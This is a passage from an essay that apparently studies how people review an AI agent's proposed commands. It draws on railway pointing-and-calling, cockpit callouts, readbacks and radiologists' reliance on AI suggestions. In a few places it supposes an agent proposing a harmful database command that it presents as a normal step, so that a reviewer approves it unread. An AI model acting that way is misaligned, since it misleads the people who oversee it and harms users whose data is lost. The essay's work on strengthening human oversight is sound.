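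Shinohara and colleagues studied a different mental task, switching between rules. Twenty people judged two digits by one of three rules, and a cue just beforehand showed which rule to use. When the rule kept changing, those who pointed at the cue and called it out then responded faster. They were no more or less accurate, and participants did not find the work more demanding. The researchers conclude that the practice helps people retrieve the rule that applies. A reviewer who has to say "this is the live database" might likewise remember its stricter rules more quickly, but only if they already know them.

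### Looking without noticing

The clearest evidence about attention comes from an eye-tracking study, *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement* (Haga, 2007), in which 20 students watched a screen with seven boxes in a row. A triangle or square appeared for three quarters of a second in one of the six outer boxes, and then a second shape appeared in the middle box. The students clicked a mouse if the two shapes matched. Half of them pointed at every shape, and the rest did not point.

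The students' gaze reached the first shape in 95.7% of trials with pointing and 75.2% without it. With pointing, their gaze also stayed on the shape longer (0.45 seconds compared with 0.37) and stopped closer to it when it fell short. Haga had deliberately made the task easy enough to do without looking properly, so both groups answered almost perfectly (97% with pointing, 98% without).

In the last of the 60 trials, he replaced the first shape with a triangle that had a gap at its tip, and afterwards asked the students whether they had noticed. He expected those who pointed to do better. Three of the ten who pointed had noticed, compared with two of the ten who kept still.

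With groups this small, the study could have detected only a huge difference, so it can't rule out a real benefit. Even so, seven out of ten people who had been pointing at every shape missed the defective one, a triangle with a gap. Their task was to tell triangles from squares, which they could do without noticing the gap. Similarly, a reviewer who has to read out the name of the database would almost certainly look at the name, but might not notice that the pattern further along the line is too broad.

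### Asking workers what could go wrong

Pointing and calling asks about the present state of things. Other practices in Japanese industry and on British railways come closer to risk naming.

In hazard prediction training (*kiken yochi*), a small team usually studies a picture of a job, lists what could go wrong, picks out the most serious hazard and agrees on a precaution. The Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association teaches it together with pointing and calling, so workers practice both finding a hazard and confirming that they have dealt with it. Because a group does the exercise before work starts, it is more like a pre-mortem than a permission prompt.

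The ministry's newsletter describes a case in which naming hazards could not have been enough. Outside contractors who repaired, loaded and cleaned ships in port had begun to have frequent accidents, partly because they did not know the particular dangers on board. A committee recommended hazard prediction training for them, but also told shipowners to give them information an outsider could not see, such as the nature of the cargo and what other work was going on nearby. One of its examples was welding and painting in the same compartment at the same time. A welder who thinks hard about the dangers of welding may not think of this one, because it depends on someone else's schedule. Reviewers have the same problem when a prompt shows them a command but not what else is using the database.

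Seino Transportation, a Japanese trucking company, went further and required every driver to answer questions about a recent accident. From June 2010, managers used the individual roll call to ask each driver why the accident had happened, how it could have been prevented, and whether the driver had ever had a close call in a similar situation. The manager commented on the answers and wrote them down. The company said drivers had already become more aware of safety, but it was still waiting to see any effect on accidents.

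This is probably the closest of these practices to a forced-response protocol, because everyone at the roll call had to say something about risk. But the questions were about an accident that had already happened to someone else, and a manager listened to the answers. A permission prompt asks about an action that is almost certainly fine, and usually nobody reads what the reviewer types.

British train drivers use a version of pointing and calling named risk-triggered commentary, which a consultancy developed for Arriva Trains Wales. Drivers say aloud what they are thinking as they drive. Sato and Bowler (2015), in *Investigating an effective method of using Risk Triggered Commentary Driving*, tried it in a simulator with nine British drivers. After passing a single yellow signal, which warns that the next may be red, the drivers repeated "next signal is red" either every two seconds or whenever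 they thought they needed to. They preferred choosing when to repeat it.

The same drivers also tried pointing and calling on two routes, one with a single signal in view at a time and the other with several. The effect was small on both, though the drivers thought the practice better suited to places with several signals, where it is easier to read the wrong one. Nine people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a driver's preference is not a measure of safety, but the results fit Mitobe and Higuchi's finding that pointing is most useful when people could confuse one thing with another.

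Sato later combined the British commentary with Japanese calling in a method he calls anticipatory calling. It is meant for drivers who know about a temporary speed limit and then forget it. He reports that 72% of the 18 speeding incidents at one railway between 2009 and 2016 happened at temporary limits, and that this kind of forgetting played a part in 69% of those. In one form, before setting off, the driver pictures the last station before the limit, imagines driving slowly from there and says so aloud. In the other, the driver repeats the limit at intervals along the way.

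He tested the first form on 42 students. They had to decide whether strings of letters were real words, but press a special key if certain words appeared, such as "pencil". One of the two groups said this instruction aloud three times and spent 30 seconds imagining themselves pressing the key. Both groups then did 200 rounds of an unrelated task before the test. The group that had rehearsed remembered to press the special key more often (p = 0.045).

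That result is only just significant. Sato also excluded nine students who could no longer state the instruction correctly afterwards, which can distort a comparison. Here it probably made the benefit look smaller, because six of the nine had not rehearsed, and all of them would have counted as failures. Rehearsal did not make students slower or less accurate on the other tasks.

This suggests that forced responses could be used before the permission prompt appears. A programmer who hands the shop's cleanup task to an agent could first say what would make them stop it, for instance "if it touches more than 40 accounts, I say no". They would then be in much the same position as the people in the experiment, who rehearsed their own intention and then carried it out themselves. The prompt would still need to show the number of accounts.

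### Do railways that use it have fewer accidents?

There seems to be no good field study comparing accident rates with and without pointing and calling. Shinohara and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the method was widely used but little studied beyond a few published reports, all of them laboratory experiments.

The nearest thing to field data comes from New York, where subway conductors have pointed and called since 1996, after an executive saw the practice on a trip to Japan. A spokeswoman told Flight Safety Australia that trains stopped in the wrong position at platforms less often within two years. This before-and-after comparison doesn't account for other changes during those years, and it covers only one error, which a conductor can detect by looking in one place. If the fall was real and the practice caused it, it fits the laboratory results fairly well.

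Japan's general rail safety record doesn't show how much pointing and calling helps, either. Sato gives a rate of 0.53 rail accidents per million train-kilometers in fiscal 2019, after a long decline, but the railways also installed protective equipment and improved their training over the same years.

Workers can't easily tell whether the practice helps, either. According to the ministry's newsletter, most checks are simple and looking again afterwards rarely turns up a mistake, so people get little sense that pointing has prevented anything. The newsletter gives this as a likely reason why some of them skip it or do it only as a formality. The Railway Technical Research Institute responded with software that lets staff experience the errors for themselves. In Shigemori, Sato and Masuda's *Experience-based PC Learning System for Human Error Prevention by Point-and-Call Checks* (2012), train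 crews who used the software became more convinced that the method works. That may well make them more willing to keep pointing, but it is not evidence that they make fewer mistakes at work.

### What carries over to an agent's proposals

The case for borrowing from the railways is strongest where reviewers approve commands without reading them. Most players in Wauters's game recognized obviously destructive commands when they were looking for them, so getting reviewers to look at all could help a great deal. In Haga's eye-tracking study, pointing reliably made people look. A reviewer could do the equivalent by typing the name of the database and the number of accounts affected before approving a command. This would work best if those two facts were the ones most likely to be wrong, because the experiments provide no evidence that people notice much beyond what they have to report.

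Pointing and calling is much less likely to help a reviewer who reads the command and finds it reasonable. In these experiments, participants could see the right answer or had just learned it. They had to avoid making a slip themselves, but didn't have to judge a plausible proposal from someone else. A reviewer could read out every part of the shop's command correctly and still not think of a customer whose address contains "greatest".

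Sato describes a train crash in which the driver read the signal correctly but still made the wrong decision. He had stopped at a red signal that did not change, and then moved on slowly, as the rules of the time allowed. Ahead he saw a repeater signal, which gives drivers advance notice of the next main signal. It showed "proceed", so he sped up and ran into a train that had stopped in front of him after hitting an animal. The repeater applied to the next stretch of track, but the other train was still on his stretch. He knew the rule against speeding up in this situation. If he had pointed at the repeater and called "proceed", the call would have been correct, but speeding up would still have been wrong.

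*Prevent Communication Error By Talk-Back and Confirmation-Talk* (Nakamura, Kitamura and colleagues, 2019) reports another railway experiment, this one with two people. It tested talk-back, in which the listener repeats a message to the speaker, and a related measure called confirmation-talk. Each halved the rate of communication errors. Talk-back works because the speaker knows what the message was and can hear when the listener has got it wrong. It does not catch a message that was wrong from the start, because the listener will repeat it accurately.

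Reviewers could still use it. Suppose the reviewer of the shop's command has to write what they expect it to do, and writes "deletes the 40 fake accounts". If the software has already counted 312 matching accounts, it can show the two numbers side by side. The reviewer then finds out that they misunderstood the command, without having to think of the danger themselves. As with talk-back, this requires a reliable source to compare the answer with. Here that source is the count, not the agent's own description of its command.

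Nishiue explains his belief in pointing and calling with a story from his first days as a conductor. He gave the signal to depart one minute early because he had not called out the departure time to confirm it. He writes that on a single track, that minute could have led to a collision. The call might well have prevented the mistake, which was the same kind of slip as in the experiments. But the driver noticed the error and kept the train at the platform. Drivers in Japan check the departure time themselves before they leave.

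## What do cockpit callouts show?

An airliner always has a second pilot who can notice a slip like that one. The flying pilot controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The monitoring pilot talks to air traffic control, reads out checklists, and watches the instruments and the flying pilot. The captain and first officer often swap these roles between flights. An AI agent and its reviewer divide the work similarly, with the agent in the flying pilot's role.

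Airlines require the two pilots to say certain things aloud. In challenge and response, one pilot reads out a checklist item, and the other checks it and gives a standard answer. A callout is a set phrase that a pilot must say at a specific moment, for instance when the autopilot changes mode (its current task, such as holding an altitude). In a readback, the pilot repeats a controller's instruction so the controller can correct any mistake.

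| Required speech | Example | What the speaker has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist response | "Landing gear?" "Down, three green" | The present state of a control or light |
| Altitude callout | "One thousand to go" | The height left before the aircraft should level off |
| Mode callout | The name of the autopilot's new mode | What the display now shows |
| Approach callout | "Unstable" | A comparison with limits the airline has fixed in advance |
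| Readback | Repeating "descend to 24,000 feet" | What the speaker heard |

Most of these callouts only require a pilot to report something. Calling "unstable" requires a judgment, but a simple one, because the airline has already defined what counts as too fast or too high. In a readback, the pilot states what they will do next, but the controller has just told them what that is. Crews set out a plan in briefings before departure and approach, but none of the phrases in the table requires a pilot to say what the aircraft should do before seeing what it does, as prediction before reveal would.

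Good monitoring is supposed to include such a prediction. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) adopts a definition from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority in which pilots compare the instruments with the values and modes they expect. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) treats monitoring as making sense of a situation rather than scanning a panel. But a pilot can make every required callout without having formed any expectation.

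### Sixty flights from the jumpseat

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), a study for NASA, provides the most detailed record of how crews use these phrases. Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 ordinary flights at three airlines from a spare seat in the cockpit. He noted every departure from written procedure that he could see, however minor.

He recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight, ranging from 1 to 38. Of these, 391 were lapses in monitoring, 194 involved checklists, and 314 involved operating the aircraft. Crews still followed the manuals in nearly everything they did. One airline's checklists contained 197 challenge and response items, each of which a pilot could get wrong in several ways, and the researchers estimated that crews deviated in probably well under 1% of opportunities.

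What worried them was that crews corrected only 18% of the deviations. The rate varied enormously by type:

| Deviation | Times seen | Times corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Callout late or omitted | 211 | 12 |
| Required verification omitted | 113 | 1 |
| Aircraft system set wrongly | 62 | 32 |
| Error on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 |
| Nobody called for a checklist when it was due | 13 | 10 |

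Pilots often corrected wrong settings but hardly ever corrected missing safeguards. The researchers suggest that this may depend on how conspicuous or dangerous the consequences are. A wrong setting may soon show up on an instrument, whereas skipping a verification usually changes nothing. In the 31 flights whose outcomes the researchers analyzed, 89% of deviations had no effect they could see beyond weakening a safeguard. Reviewers who approve an agent's commands without reading them usually get no feedback either.

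The 18% covers late phrases and other minor errors, so it is not a catch rate for serious ones. Klinect and colleagues earlier found that crews on ordinary flights caught 36% of errors, and Thomas and Petrilli reported 63% in a simulator. Berman also worked alone, so nobody could check his counts.

In 43 cases, a pilot answered a checklist item without looking at it, answered before looking, or said it was correctly set when it wasn't. Berman used the direction of pilots' heads to judge where they were looking, so he could have missed a glance at a switch or recorded one that didn't happen.

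The most common lapse involved the "one thousand to go" callout, which crews omitted or made late roughly a third of the time. An automatic chime gives the same warning at about the same moment, and pilots often waited for it. The callout then adds little protection, because it depends on the device it is supposed to back up. If the autopilot is set up wrongly, the chime may not sound, and a pilot who relies on it may say nothing either. A forced response could lose its value in the same way if the reviewer copies the software's warning into the answer box.

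The approach callouts failed more seriously. Nine approaches were not within the airline's limits by the required altitude, so the rules called for the crews to abandon the landing. One crew did so. The other eight landed after bringing the aircraft within limits, one of them only 200 feet above the ground. The researchers suggest that a monitoring pilot may stay silent because the flying pilot seems to know about the problem already or is too busy to be interrupted.

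This weakens the case for relying on a limit stated in advance, such as "if it touches more than 40 accounts, I say no". The pilots had firm limits and a colleague beside them, and most still continued. Software that blocks the database change once the count passes 40 would not depend on the reviewer keeping to the limit.

### The right words for the wrong setting

A spoken answer can also be false without the speaker knowing it. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Boeing 757 that ran off the end of the runway at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. After touchdown, the captain called "deployed", the callout for raised speedbrakes, the wing panels that help an aircraft stop, but a mechanical defect had kept them down. He could have raised them by hand, but he had made the callout by rote and did not realize they were still down. He also called "two in reverse", although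 neither of the devices that redirect engine thrust to slow the aircraft had fully deployed.

In another accident the agency describes, the flaps, the movable surfaces at the back of the wings, were in the wrong position. When a Hawker 800 jet landed at Owatonna, Minnesota, its copilot called "we're dumped", meaning that the flaps had moved to a position that removes the wings' lift so that the aircraft can slow down. But they had not moved all the way. When the aircraft didn't slow as expected, the pilot tried too late to take off again, and the jet crashed.

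Dismukes and Berman explain how expectation can produce such an answer. A pilot has seen the same switch in the right position on a great many flights and may have set it only moments earlier. The pilot then glances at it briefly and "sees" the usual position even when the switch is in a different one. The pilot may also mistake a memory of setting it on an earlier flight for a memory of setting it today. After enough repetition, the pilot may respond to the challenge automatically, without checking the switch or noticing the omission. In Haga's eye-tracking study, most of the students who pointed at every shape missed the defective triangle. Pilots seem to be open to the same failure even after years of training.

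A 2005 crash shows another way a short answer can hide an error. A Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Larnaca, Cyprus, with its cabin pressure control set to manual, where maintenance staff had apparently left it. The pilots missed this in their preparations and on two checklists. They then mistook the cabin pressure warning for a different one and kept climbing until they lost consciousness. All 121 people on board died.

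*Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, describes an imagined scene in which pilots miss the setting. The first officer reads out "Pressurization?" The captain looks at the selector for the destination airport's altitude and answers "Set". That selector may well be set correctly, but the fault is in another control. The researchers' NASA report therefore recommends reducing the number of checklist items that cover several components and specifying a response for each component.

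A reviewer who types "checked" under a database command could make the same mistake by checking the command's pattern but not the database. A separate box for each fact would make that mistake harder, though the reviewer could still fill in the usual database name from habit.

Checklists sometimes fail even when lives depend on them. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) lists 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and the associated checklist did not catch it. The paper also lists three takeoffs in which the crew had not set the flaps and the automatic warning failed too: two in the United States, in 1987 and 1988, and one in Madrid in 2008. Such a warning normally catches the error when a checklist fails, so crews can run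 checklists without really checking for a long time before an accident happens.

### Do pilots look at the modes they call?

Mode callouts have a clearer purpose than most, because autopilots can change mode on their own and surprise the crew. The current modes appear as abbreviations in a small strip on the main flight display. Calling out each change is supposed to make pilots read the strip.

Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker tracked the eyes of professional pilots in 2006 to see whether they looked at the new mode when the autopilot changed mode. According to Sarter's summary, 12 pilots took part in simulated flights from Amsterdam to London, during which the autopilot changed mode 418 times. The pilots looked at the new mode within 10 seconds in 47% of cases, within the following 10 seconds in another 13%, and never in the remaining 40%. They were no more likely to look when the autopilot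 had made the change by itself than when a pilot had selected it.

These percentages show how often pilots could have announced a mode without looking, but not how often they did, because the percentages cover all mode changes, including any that nobody called out. A pilot who presses a button and names the mode from memory is reporting what they asked for, which may not be what the autopilot is doing.

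The flying pilot looked at 56% of the changes and the monitoring pilot at 65%. If their lapses were independent, both would miss about 15% of changes (44% of 35%). But busy moments probably distract both pilots at once, which would make the true figure higher.

Looking at a display was not enough for pilots to notice an error either. In an experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), 20 experienced pilots each flew a Boeing 747 simulator for an hour. On average, they looked at the mode display only 2.5% of the time, and a typical glance lasted 0.4 seconds. At three points, the researchers made the display show the wrong mode for that phase of the flight. Between 10 and 12 pilots looked at the display each time, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed the error.

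A callout would not necessarily have helped the other pilots, who could have read the wrong mode aloud correctly and still missed the error unless they knew which mode should have been there. The false modes also had no effect on how the simulated aircraft flew. Pilots mostly watch speed, altitude and attitude (the angle of the aircraft), and these gave no sign of trouble, so neglecting the display was less careless than it sounds. A reviewer can't rely on results in this way, because they approve the agent's command before it runs.

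One remedy would be for pilots to call out the next mode before it appears, making the callout a prediction that the display then confirms or contradicts. Neither experiment tested this, and it would add to the talking that pilots already find excessive. In a 2016 recommendation to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, an advisory committee described research on the effectiveness of mode callouts as mixed. Airlines told an earlier working group that calling out every change was a burden and could be counterproductive when the change was normal and expected. Crews missed callouts when busy, and observers saw them skip others on purpose.

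Calling out only unexpected changes would reduce the burden, but pilots can't call out a change they haven't seen, and they won't call out a wrong mode if they think it is normal. Any protocol that lets reviewers decide which agent actions need a written answer has the same problem.

Recent guidance focuses on monitoring as a whole. IFALPA's *Enhancing Pilot Monitoring*, a leaflet from the international federation of airline pilots' associations, calls for renewed attention to the monitoring duties of both pilots, including the one flying. Sarter finds that existing guidance tends to describe the desired result without explaining how to achieve it. She sees promise in eye trackers, which some airlines are introducing in training to show instructors what a pilot is looking at.

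Van den Eijkel et al. (2025) conclude from an experiment that flying by hand does not necessarily help pilots detect problems that the displays don't show. They emphasize the value of "back-driven" controls, which move in the pilot's hands as the autopilot steers. Reviewers, too, may benefit less from an extra task than from better information about what the agent is doing.

### Wrong readbacks that nobody corrects

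In a readback, aviation's form of talk-back, a pilot repeats an instruction to the controller who gave it, so the controller knows the right answer. Controllers still leave many errors uncorrected. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) reviews studies of recorded radio traffic. In Cardosi's recordings from control towers in the 1990s, pilots repeated at most 1% of instructions wrongly, and controllers left 40% of those errors uncorrected. A later study of controllers who guide aircraft near airports found errors in 6% of readbacks, and controllers left 92% of those errors uncorrected. Different methods may explain much of the gap, so neither study's figures should be treated as general rates.

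A readback can differ from the instruction and still be acceptable, which makes checking it harder. In an example from New York's Kennedy airport, a controller told a pilot to turn right onto taxiway Alfa and stop before Juliet. The pilot repeated both names but not the turn. The controller let it pass, possibly because the route made the turn obvious. Controllers hear harmless differences like this all day and have to pick out the rare difference that matters. A reviewer who compares predictions with an agent's proposals has the same task but lacks the controller's certainty about the right answer.

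Missed errors also rarely lead to trouble. Chen and colleagues assume that about 500 US towers each use two radio frequencies, with one wrong readback per hour on each frequency. Over six years, they attribute 129 runway incursions, in which an aircraft is on a runway without permission, to wrong readbacks, or one incursion for every 407,000 wrong readbacks. A controller could miss such errors for a whole career without seeing one cause an incursion, though a single incursion can be catastrophic.

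The researchers, from the nonprofit MITRE Corporation, propose software that listens to both sides and alerts the controller to a mismatch. Ten retired controllers advised on the design. They liked delaying the alert until the controller had had a chance to respond, which leaves the first check with a person. They rejected a feature that would suggest the correcting command, because they felt it took too much of the decision away from the controller. The remaining problem is to define which differences should trigger an alert.

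### When nobody is listening

The contribution of callouts to aviation's safety record is hard to isolate, because airlines introduced and revised them alongside changes to training, checklists, warning systems and automation, and no comparable fleet flew without them. For instance, many airlines redesigned their checklists after a critical study by Degani and Wiener in 1993. Many later renamed the "pilot not flying" the "monitoring pilot" and spelled out that pilot's duties.

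Accident statistics can't settle the matter either, because they cover only flights on which the defenses failed. The NTSB found in 1994 that inadequate monitoring or challenging played a part in 84% of major airline accidents attributed to crew error. Berman's observations have a similar gap. If the need to answer aloud made a pilot look up and quietly fix a switch, Berman may have had no deviation to record.

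The usual argument for callouts is that a pilot who forgets to check something gives no outward sign, but a colleague can notice a missing phrase or a hesitant answer. Dismukes and Berman saw this work. When one pilot forgot to call for a checklist, the other usually suggested it. On one flight, the captain had not tuned his navigation radio, and a checklist item later helped the crew discover the mistake. One first officer pointed at the overhead switches while calling them out, much as Japanese railway workers do, which drew both pilots' attention to the switches.

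But the second person has to notice that something is missing, and crews corrected only 12 of 211 late or omitted callouts. A false "set" also sounds the same as a true one. Even an accurate warning may go unnoticed. Sarter describes a case from a French study of abandoned landings. The flying pilot was entering new settings while the aircraft climbed past its target of 2,500 feet, and he did not notice even when his copilot called out that they were passing 3,000.

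Rank also affects who speaks up or who gets an answer. Captains pointed out 27.9% of deviations by first officers who were flying, while first officers pointed out only 12.1% of deviations by captains who were flying. Berman couldn't tell whether first officers noticed less or kept more to themselves. A reviewer who believes an agent knows more than they do may be in a position closer to the first officer's. The researchers suggest that callouts with a specific figure, such as "twenty knots fast", would make it easier to challenge a captain.

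A reviewer of an agent's commands usually has no colleague to hear the answer. Of the deviations that someone corrected in Berman's flights, the other pilot caught 63%, and people outside the cockpit, such as controllers, caught most of the rest. The pilot who had made the deviation caught 17%, or about 3% of all 899 deviations. These figures understate how well people correct themselves, because the other pilot often caught the deviation first. Still, a reviewer who types an answer that nobody reads can benefit only from the callout's effect on the speaker. The cockpit evidence for that effect is weaker than the evidence from the railway experiments, which tested people on their own.

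Software could check some of the responses. Dismukes and Berman point to electronic checklists that sense whether a pilot has moved a switch, so that a false "set" is caught. A program could check a reviewer's count of accounts in the same way, but not an answer like "I have considered the risks".

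## What does radiology show about judging before seeing the machine's answer?

Many radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, now use AI software that marks suspicious areas or suggests a diagnosis. Unlike pilots making callouts, they often commit to a judgment before they see the software's, and researchers have compared this with other orders of work. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes three points at which the software's result can be introduced. Breast screening also uses an older arrangement called double reading, in which two people examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The second reader is "blinded" if they don't know what the first decided.

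| Order of work | What the radiologist knows when judging | Nearest equivalent for an agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| Read first, then see the AI result | The image | Prediction before reveal |
| See both together | The image and the AI result | A permission prompt |
| AI reads first and picks out candidates | Mainly what the AI picked out | Review of flagged actions only |
| Second reader, blinded | The image | Two people who each decide separately |
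| Second reader, not blinded | The image and a colleague's verdict | A permission prompt |

### How far radiologists follow a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

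| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience hardly mattered when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group was correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

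These percentages compare mammograms with right suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the same people would have done with no suggestion. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that the AI was simulated and wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that specialists follow wrong advice, but it doesn't reliably show how often they do so at work.

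An AI system can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these cases less, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that they coped much better with the AI's false alarms.

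This study is small and has an unusually large share of AI errors, but it is the closer parallel to a permission prompt. An agent that proposes a harmful command usually presents it as a normal step, so the reviewer sees no warning to disagree with.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested AI as an aid during reading. Three radiologists double-read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and discussed the suspicious ones. Six weeks later they repeated this with the AI's scores and marks on the screen. With AI, the share of cancers they found fell from 81% to 75%, while their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 67% to 86%.

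When individual readers changed their judgment, they dropped a suspicion of cancer 168 times and added one only 6 times. Dropping it was right in 111 cases, but in the other 57 the woman had cancer. The AI alone found 69% of cancers, fewer than the radiologists did, and correctly cleared 96% of healthy women, more than they did. Seeing its results therefore seems to have moved the radiologists toward missing more cancers and raising fewer false alarms. However, the session with AI always came second, so practice could explain part of the change.

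AI shown alongside an image can also help. Sánchez cites MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading. In studies reviewed in *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, trained radiologists with AI beside the scan found more of what they were looking for but also raised more false alarms. A review sequence that keeps the AI from influencing radiologists will therefore block some good advice as well as bad.

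The study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues is also relevant to how reviewers are tested. Radiologists who read the same mammograms in ordinary screening years earlier found 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The study's radiologists, working without AI, found 81% and cleared 67%. The researchers think that readers gradually realized how common cancer was on their list and began flagging mammograms more readily. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups had different information about each woman, but it supports Wauters's warning about his browser game, in which threats were far more common than in real work.

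### Committing to an answer first

The most direct test of judging first is *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven of them saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other eight entered provisional answers first, then saw the AI's answers and could revise their own. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

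| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Found the AI useful | 36% of images | 17% of images |

*Only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

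Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer followed it less, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists (94%), so those who followed it less missed some correct answers and avoided some wrong ones, and the two effects nearly canceled out. The gain of four percentage points when the AI was wrong matters most for catching bad actions, but with so few participants it could easily be due to chance.

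The software showed a red flag when its confidence in a finding reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. For those who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%. Findings just above and just below the threshold should look much alike, so most of each increase probably comes from the flag. Answering first roughly halved the flag's effect but did not remove it. The remaining effect is odd, given how seldom these radiologists changed their answers.

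Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's results revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. Many spent little time on the AI's results. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 9% of cases, compared with 22% for radiologists who had seen the AI's results from the start. The researchers compare looking at the AI's results after answering to an interruption, because people have to reopen a question they had already settled.

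A reviewer who has written a prediction could become attached to it in the same way. The protocol requires reviewers to explain every mismatch, which is meant to prevent this. Fogliato and colleagues similarly suggest having radiologists write down their reasons when they disagree with a confident AI on a critical finding, but did not test the idea.

For findings that needed immediate care, it made little difference whether radiologists answered before seeing the AI's answers. They reported 67% of the ones the AI flagged when they saw its answers from the start and 65% when they answered first. The researchers suggest that radiologists may already have worked harder on these findings. If so, answering first helps mainly when a reviewer would otherwise not have looked closely, which is more likely with a routine shell command than with an obviously risky one.

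Answering before seeing the machine's answer took no longer, with a median of about two and a half minutes per image either way. But everyone had to fill in the same form of 33 findings, whereas answering first would add work for a reviewer who now only clicks "approve".

Reading the image first also doesn't rule out being misled by the AI later. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which researchers distinguish two errors. A reader who sees the AI's advice first may follow it without analyzing the image, while one who sees it afterwards may give up a correct first impression for a wrong suggestion. The veterinary radiologists revised too little for the second error to do much damage, but a reviewer who believes that the agent knows the database better might revise far more.

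A 2026 trial with 70 clinicians, who were not reading scans, comes closer to that situation. Koshy, Olson and colleagues had doctors work through diagnostic problems with an AI system that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. The system then wrote a comparison of the two opinions and pointed out where they disagreed. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* gives the average scores:

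- 75% for doctors with conventional resources only
- 82% for doctors who gave their opinion first
- 85% for doctors who saw the AI's opinion first
- 87% for the AI alone

Overall, scores did not differ significantly between doctors who saw the AI's answer first and doctors who gave their own first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, those who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9% better. If the AI is usually better than the person, making the person commit first can lead to worse answers. These scores measure the quality of the doctors' answers, not how often they caught a bad suggestion, so a reviewer whose job is to stop rare disasters might still do better to judge before seeing the AI's answer.

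Hospitals may also have a legal reason to prefer reading first. In one study, mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient when a radiologist had missed something after a single reading with AI feedback than when the radiologist had read the image both before and after the AI feedback. With two readings, jurors judged the radiologist about as they did when no AI was involved. The researcher Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, that reading twice takes longer but should reduce legal liability. A company could require a forced response from people who review agents' actions for the same reason, and would then have a record of careful review whether or not the review caught anything.

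### Hiding the first reader's verdict

Double reading, in which two people read each mammogram, provides far more data. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analyzed mammograms from 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centers. About a third had a blinded second reader, who could not see the first reader's decision. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second reader disagreed in 38.6% of cases if blinded and in 33.0% if not, so some second readers evidently went along with the first reader's recall.

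Second readers did not seem to copy a clean verdict. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious at a woman's first screening, the second reader recalled her in 2.3% of cases, whether or not they knew the first reader's verdict. That is more encouraging for agent review than the eye-tracking result, since an agent's proposal is more like a clean verdict than an alarm. But hiding the verdict conceals very little, because about 95% of first readings are clean, and a second reader who isn't told the verdict will assume it was clean and nearly always be right.

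Whether blinding found more cancers depended on what happened when readers disagreed. Cooper and colleagues review an earlier Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, in which the screening program alternated monthly between blinded and non-blinded reading and any disagreement led to a recall. In follow-up work, a third reader decided afterwards which of the disputed women to recall. The English centers also had a third reader or a group settle disagreements.

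| | Sensitivity, blinded | Sensitivity, not blinded | Women recalled, blinded | Women recalled, not blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, every disagreement leads to a recall | 83.1% | 75.5% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Netherlands, a third reader decides | 76% | 72.7% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| England, a third reader or group decides | 82.4% | 82.6% | 4.0% | 4.2% |

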